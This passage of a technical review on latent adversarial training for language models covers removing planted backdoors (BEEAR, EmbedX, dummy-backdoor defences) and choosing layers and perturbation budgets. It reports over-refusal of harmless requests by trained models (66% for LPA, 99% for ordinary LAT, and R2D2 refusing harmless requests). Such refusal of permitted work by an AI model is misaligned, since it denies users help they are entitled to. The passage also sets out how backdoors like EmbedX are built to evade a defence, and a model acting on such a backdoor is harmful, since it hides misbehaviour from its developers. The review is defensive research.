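The number of perturbed tokens mattered less. Perturbing from five to nine tokens worked on all eight models, even though the triggers ranged from two to 60 tokens. The perturbation imitates the trigger's effect on the last tokens, so it doesn't need to match the trigger's length.

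Helpfulness collapsed when BEEAR was trained without ordinary conversations. With 150 safety examples, about 50 ordinary conversations were enough to preserve it, and a wide range of ratios of the two worked. The training loss on ordinary conversations serves the same purpose as the benign term in other forms of LAT.

### Shared and separate perturbations

If both adversaries may perturb the same positions by up to the same ε, separate perturbations always do at least as much damage as a shared one. Writing Lᵢ for the loss on prompt i,

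average over i of max over δᵢ of Lᵢ(δᵢ) ≥ max over δ of average over i of Lᵢ(δ)

because the adversary on the left can always pick the same δ for every prompt. A model that resists every separate perturbation therefore resists every shared one too.

In practice the search finds only one perturbation per prompt, and it may be unrelated to the backdoor. As an invented example, suppose each prompt's gradient has a part of length 1 in the backdoor's direction and a perpendicular part of length 3 specific to that prompt. The cosine between the gradient and the backdoor's direction is then 1/√10, or about 0.32. A search for one perturbation shared by 150 prompts averages their gradients. This leaves the common part unchanged but shrinks the prompt-specific parts to about 3/√150 = 0.24, if they point in unrelated directions. The cosine rises to 0.97, so the shared search moves almost exactly in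 the backdoor's direction.

This advantage disappears if the trigger shifts different prompts in different directions. The shared search may also find something other than the backdoor, because its goal is met by any perturbation that makes the model start its answer with "Sure", including one that switches off refusals in general. Training against such a perturbation would still stop a backdoor that works by switching off refusals, as seven of the eight tested do. Zeng and colleagues don't report how closely the perturbations they found match the shifts caused by the real triggers.

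No experiment has compared the two approaches with everything else held equal. The results are close on the two models that both groups used. With the trigger present, CalatheaOrnata had a reward of 2.71 after BEEAR and 2.43 after DPO with LAT and approximate triggers. GlobalWarmingIsReal! scored 2.75 after BEEAR, and 2.52 or 2.97 after DPO with LAT, depending on whether training included approximate triggers. The two groups measured different rewards for the second model before removal (−7.50 and −10.10), so small differences between their results mean little. Still, a shared perturbation of five tokens at one layer did about as well as separate perturbations at four layers. Sheshadri and colleagues speculated that shared attacks might better target the main mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour.

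### What the developer has to know

Both methods work without the trigger, but they need examples of the bad behaviour and are less effective if the developer guesses that behaviour poorly. The word "Sure" was enough of an example for seven of the eight models because their backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. For the insecure-code model, the examples were 1,000 held-out samples from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real developer would rarely have such closely matched examples, so the drop from eight insecure programs to none is a best case.

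A further BEEAR experiment varied how closely the harmful requests used in removal training matched those the backdoor covered. The backdoor covered six categories of harmful request, and the trigger worked 90.5% of the time before removal. Training on the same six categories cut this to 9.4%, and training on a general set of harmful requests cut it to 12.7%. Training on five entirely different categories also helped, but less, cutting it to 28.3%.

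All these categories involve harmful requests that the model should refuse. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to do worse if the backdoor does something else, such as inserting a particular web link into answers. A developer guarding against jailbreaks would have no reason to list links among the unwanted outputs, and a perturbation that produces "Sure" might not be close to the state that produces the link. Untargeted LAT doesn't require the developer to guess what the backdoor does, but its mixed results on Llama-2 suggest that it may miss such a backdoor too.

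### Harder backdoors

An attacker who knows how BEEAR works can try to avoid the large, uniform shift that it searches for. EmbedX, a newer attack on a model's embedding layer, constrains the shift that its triggers cause. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that EmbedX's creators found BEEAR almost useless against it. In the review's own experiments, on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the constraints also made the backdoor much more resistant. BEEAR's success against backdoors that cause excessive refusals depended on the model.

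The EmbedX experiments used sentiment and news classification, where a triggered model gives a fixed label. BEEAR was built to stop harmful compliance, which is a very different behaviour, and this mismatch may explain part of its failure. The review tested only BEEAR, so the result doesn't rule out LAT with separate perturbations. If EmbedX keeps the triggered activation close to the ordinary one, even a modest budget may be enough to reach it, provided the search finds the right direction.

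Two other studies from 2026 avoid searching for a perturbation. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the developer plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to that trigger. The known and unknown backdoors change the model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the others. This method removed unknown backdoors more effectively than representative existing defences and preserved more general performance. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also found that training a model to ignore one trigger could suppress untargeted ones. They found this in three model families with backdoors introduced during pretraining or continued pretraining.

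A developer could choose settings for LAT by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model, trying several layers and perturbation budgets on that copy, and measuring which ones remove the backdoor and whether any make it stronger. How well the chosen settings work on an unknown backdoor would depend on how closely it resembles the planted one, so it would be sensible to plant several that differ in trigger and behaviour.

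## How researchers have tuned these settings

No formula gives the right layer or perturbation budget for a new model, so researchers either train many models and compare them or copy settings from an earlier paper.

### Published settings

Three papers from 2026 extend the range of settings tried. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses LAT to stop language models from leaking protected information. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* trains against embedding attacks with almost no size limit. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* applies LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". In this method, called latent personality alignment (LPA), the adversary pushes the model to agree with each statement, and training teaches the model to disagree.

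In the table below, a dash means that the paper's description of its method does not give the value. Semicolons separate values for different models.

| Study | Model | Layers | Budget and unit | Search steps; step size | Benign data | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Several, values – | – | No separate term | Layer sweep |
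| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Several, values – | – | No separate term | Layer sweep |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | Several, values – | – | No separate term | Layer sweep |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat; Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | L2 limit for each layer, values – | – | UltraChat | Layers by trial and error, budget by sweep |
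| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five backdoored models | 4, 12, 20, 28 | L2 limit for each layer, values – | – | "Helpful" part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data | Same |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, unlearning with RMU | Zephyr-7B | Just before RMU's target layer | L2, value – | – | WikiText | Trial of several layer combinations, budget by sweep |
| Zeng and colleagues | Eight backdoored 7B models | 9 of 32, last five tokens | No limit | Enough to converge; – | 300 chatbot conversations | Tests with the real triggers |
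| Xhonneux and colleagues | Five models, 2B to 7B | Embeddings | 0.05 to 0.1 of average embedding length, L2 per token (appendix: up to 0.3) | 10; 0.0001 for 7B models | UltraChat for CAT, none for CAPO | Limited search |
| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B; Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24 | 6, L2 | 16; 0.001 | – | One fixed recipe |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment* (LPA) | Qwen3-8B; Llama-3-8B; Mistral-7B | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6, L2 | 16; – | None | Tuned on Qwen3-8B, then reused |
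| *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training*, LAT baseline | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen-2.5-3B; Pythia-1.4B | 4; 8; 4 (last 20 tokens) | 1.0; 1.5; 0.5 | 8; – | Unperturbed training examples | Sweep of layer and budget for each model |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Ministral-8B; Gemma-2-9B; OLMo-2-7B | 7, 16, 25, 32; 8, 19, 29, 38; 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2, L2 | 8; 0.001 | Harmless prompts and a KL penalty | One recipe scaled by depth |
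| *Closing the Distribution Gap* | Llama-3-8B; Qwen2.5-14B | Embeddings | 10,000,000 | 20; 40, both with size 0.1 | Half of the training data | – |

Assogba and colleagues and the LPA researchers both used a perturbation budget of 6, along with 16 search steps, rank-64 adapters and four weight updates per search. Assogba and colleagues say they followed the original LAT procedure, so both groups probably started from the code that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Their shared budget is therefore weaker evidence for that value than two independent choices would be, although the LPA researchers did try other layers and budgets on Qwen3-8B.

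The *Trusted Model Environment* recipe places its attacks at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each network's depth, which makes more sense than using the same layer numbers in networks of different depths. But it keeps the perturbation budget at 2 for all three models, regardless of the length of their activations. The fixed budget may not matter, since eight steps that each move every entry by 0.001 would produce a perturbation with a length of only about 0.5 per token.

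*Closing the Distribution Gap* uses a perturbation budget of 10 million, which is too large to limit the adversary, so the number and size of its steps determine how far it can move. The adversary takes 40 steps on the larger model and 20 on the smaller one, so it can move about twice as far on the larger model if the optimiser's steps are of similar length in both.

### How they chose layers and budgets

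After sweeping layers for high ordinary and adversarial scores, Casper and colleagues pooled checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from runs with different budgets. Suppose four checkpoints have these scores:

| Checkpoint | General performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 78 | 55 |
| C | 77 | 50 |
| D | 74 | 60 |

Checkpoint B beats checkpoint C on both robustness and general performance, so the Pareto frontier consists of A, B and D. Casper and colleagues compared methods by the area under each one's frontier, so they didn't have to decide how much general performance to give up for a gain in robustness. A developer still has to decide this, because they can deploy only one checkpoint.

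Sheshadri and colleagues swept the perturbation budget for each task, but they don't say how they weighed robustness against general performance when choosing a value. They also don't say whether they used the same budget at every layer. Testing five values takes five runs if all layers share a budget, but testing every combination takes 5⁴ = 625 runs if four layers have separate budgets.

The LPA researchers also tuned the length of training. They stopped at the step where the model was most robust without a measurable drop in benchmark scores, which was step 30 for Qwen3-8B. To compare variants of their method, they measured the general performance of checkpoints that had reached an attack success rate of 5% or less on direct harmful requests, since performance differences are easier to interpret when the models are similarly robust.

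The stopping rule depended on MMLU, school mathematics and a test of truthfulness, none of which measures over-refusal well. On a separate set of harmless requests that look harmful, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% and the LPA model refused 66%. A model trained with ordinary LAT to a comparable attack success rate refused 99%.

Researchers who copy a setting from earlier work may be using it for a task it wasn't chosen for. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* adopts layer 4 of Llama-2 as the best configuration found by Casper and colleagues, but they had not chosen it for refusal training.

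### Whether the comparisons are fair

Casper and colleagues conclude that "LAT in the optimal layer" usually beats adversarial training on inputs. They tested both methods with several perturbation budgets, several checkpoints and the same two ways of measuring perturbation size. They tested LAT in more configurations only because they also varied the layer.

Even if all layers were equally good, the best of several would look better than average by chance. Suppose 12 layers have the same true robustness and results vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run per layer, the best result would average 1.6 points above the true value. Averaging three runs per layer would reduce this bias to 0.9 points. Retraining at the chosen layer with new random seeds and reporting only those runs would remove it.

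Pareto frontiers have a similar problem. Adding a checkpoint can improve a frontier but never worsen it, which favours the less predictable method. If two methods both average 50 points of robustness, with standard deviations of 2 and 6, the best of 20 runs will be about 54 for the first and 61 for the second, but a developer who trains one model should expect 50 from either. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable than input attacks, so LAT's frontier may overstate what a typical run achieves.

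They also selected settings using some of the attacks in their final test. Their published layer sweep for DeBERTa used the same human-written adversarial passages as the main comparison. They did not train on those passages with LAT, but used them to help identify the best layer. A developer defending against an unforeseen attack has no examples of that attack to tune on. Sheshadri and colleagues do not say which attacks they used to choose their budgets, so their jailbreak results may have the same weakness.

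It is a cleaner check to test settings on a model that wasn't used to tune them. The LPA researchers reused their Qwen3-8B settings on Llama-3 and Mistral, and the method still worked. However, they report Mistral's results after eight training steps instead of 30, so the transfer was incomplete.

When LAT is the baseline, researchers may tune it less than their own method. Assogba and colleagues used one LAT recipe throughout, but they varied the learning rate and loss weight of circuit breakers between models and tried many strengths and feature counts for their own steering method. The lack of tuning may partly explain why LAT reduced general performance so much in their tests.

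*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* sweeps LAT's layer and perturbation budget for each model, which makes the comparison fairer to LAT. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 2% of the time against LAT and 8% against embedding-space training. But the LAT runs updated every weight, while the embedding-space runs updated less than 1% of them, which could explain LAT's lead.

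The format of test prompts can also change which method looks best. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations used the template when testing safety but not when testing general performance. When the template was used, R2D2 often refused harmless requests, a problem the earlier tests had missed.

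### Choosing settings for an unknown backdoor

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no robustness score to use when choosing settings. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the MT-Bench score stabilised, but the model could still have a backdoor at that point.

The most direct substitute for the missing robustness score is to plant known backdoors in copies of the model, as suggested earlier. To avoid fitting the settings to particular triggers, a developer can choose them on some of the planted backdoors and test them on the rest. The number of test backdoors limits the conclusion. If the settings fail on a share p of similar backdoors, the chance of removing all eight in a test is

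(1 − p)⁸

If a method fails on a fraction p of backdoors like the planted ones, the chance that it succeeds on eight out of eight is (1 − p)^8, which equals 5% when p is 0.31. Eight successes are therefore compatible with failure on nearly a third of similar backdoors. Thirty successes out of thirty would bring that figure below 10%. Both figures assume that the real backdoor comes from the same population as the planted ones, which the developer can't check.

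The practice runs should use the same training data as the real run, since the dataset determined whether LAT or embedding attacks did better against the Llama-2 trojans. Planting a backdoor can change the model's activations, so a perturbation budget chosen on the backdoored copy may need rescaling for the original.

Triggers reconstructed by a red team are another substitute. Sheshadri and colleagues added such triggers to the training data, but a developer could hold some back and use them to compare settings. Resistance to ordinary jailbreaks is a less reliable guide, because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests and still respond to its trigger.

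### Keeping training stable

Casper and colleagues warn that LAT's perturbation size is hard to interpret and that LAT takes more effort to configure than input attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues say the choice of dataset also strongly affects the result. To keep training stable, they had to handle NaN values ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) and interleave ordinary fine-tuning.

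They do not explain what caused the NaN values. The log(1 − P) term in the refusal loss is a likely source, because a targeted adversary pushes P towards 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any value between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to 1, so 1 − P becomes zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. A single invalid update can then spread through the weights and ruin the model. Calculating the loss in a more precise format and skipping batches with invalid gradients should prevent this.

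Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same log(1 − P) term in embedding-space training but could not find a robust model that kept any general performance, so they minimised log P instead. Log P has no lower limit, so a model could keep reducing its loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. To limit this, they cut the gradient to a thousandth of its size beyond a chosen point. Sheshadri and colleagues got good results with log(1 − P), though. The two groups' methods differ in other ways too, but a developer who changes the loss should expect to tune the budget again.

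Neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the frozen reference model in a preference loss. Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing it made training unstable.

Combining several kinds of attack can also make training unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues ran into this when they added LAT to R2D2, and they left the combination to future work.

### Larger models and automatic tuning

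All the hidden-layer experiments in the table used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the largest being Gemma-2-9B. Researchers have trained larger models only with related methods, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the table and a version of the same model trained with MixAT.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes training Vicuna-13B against text suffixes, with all settings carried over from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on suffixes of only 20 tokens cut GCG's success rate from nearly 99% to around 10% in the worst case. This gives some support for reusing settings on larger models, but it doesn't test whether a layer choice or latent perturbation budget would transfer, because text attacks have neither.

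No published work appears to search for LAT's layer and budget automatically. The closest methods replace part of the sweep with a measurement. Altinisik and colleagues choose the layer by intrinsic dimension, Gu and colleagues choose it by how easily noise breaks the model's refusals, and Kumari and colleagues set the budget by how far input attacks move the activations. None of these methods has been tested on a large chat model with a PGD adversary in its hidden layers.

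Eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation in LAT, so a search that used less compute would make larger sweeps practical. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* tests one shortcut, which computes the perturbations on a copy of the model with some neurons removed. For Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of the neurons in the copy's feed-forward blocks raised GCG's success rate against the trained model from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%. A weak search can therefore ruin the training even when the perturbation budget and the number of steps look reasonable.

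### A tuning procedure

The steps below are based on this experience. A step is marked "tested" if at least one study used it and reported that it worked, and "inferred" if it is based on problems in published work.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve some attacks for the final test, and use the chat template in every test. | Inferred | Some studies selected and tested on the same attacks, and leaving out the template hid refusals |
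| 2. Train once with ε = 0 to measure the effect of the data and fine-tuning alone. | Tested | Refusal training served as this control for Llama-2 and Llama-3 |
| 3. Add ordinary data or a KL penalty, and guard against NaN values. | Tested | Sheshadri and colleagues found both kinds of safeguard key to stability |
| 4. Measure activation lengths, and set the budget at each layer as a share of them. | Tested within one model, inferred between models | Casper and colleagues did this in their DeBERTa sweep |
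| 5. Vary layer and budget together, starting between one eighth and just under half of the way through the network. | Joint sweep tested, starting range inferred | The best budget changed with the layer in RMU, and the best pair differed between models in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* |
| 6. Record the length of each perturbation and how often it produces the bad output. | Inferred | Short steps or a poor search can make the adversary weaker than ε suggests |
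| 7. Save checkpoints, and stop before general performance or compliance with harmless requests falls too far. | Stopping by benchmarks tested, compliance check inferred | The LPA model kept its benchmark scores but refused more harmless requests |
| 8. Retrain the chosen setting with new random seeds, then run the reserved attacks once. | Inferred | This removes the advantage of picking the best of many runs |

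For an unknown backdoor, planted backdoors take the place of the attacks in steps 1 and 8.

Testing three layers at four budgets takes 12 runs, and the control and three repeats bring the total to 16. Sheshadri and colleagues report that a run takes at most 12 hours for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so all 16 would take at most 192 GPU hours. LPA runs finish within minutes, so a developer could use them first to narrow the range of layers, although nobody has tested whether the best layers for LPA also suit refusal training.

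A developer who can do only four or five runs should probably pick one layer in the starting range and use the runs to try different perturbation budgets. Neighbouring layers gave similar results in the DeBERTa sweep, but a badly chosen budget can make the adversary ineffective or make the model refuse harmless requests.
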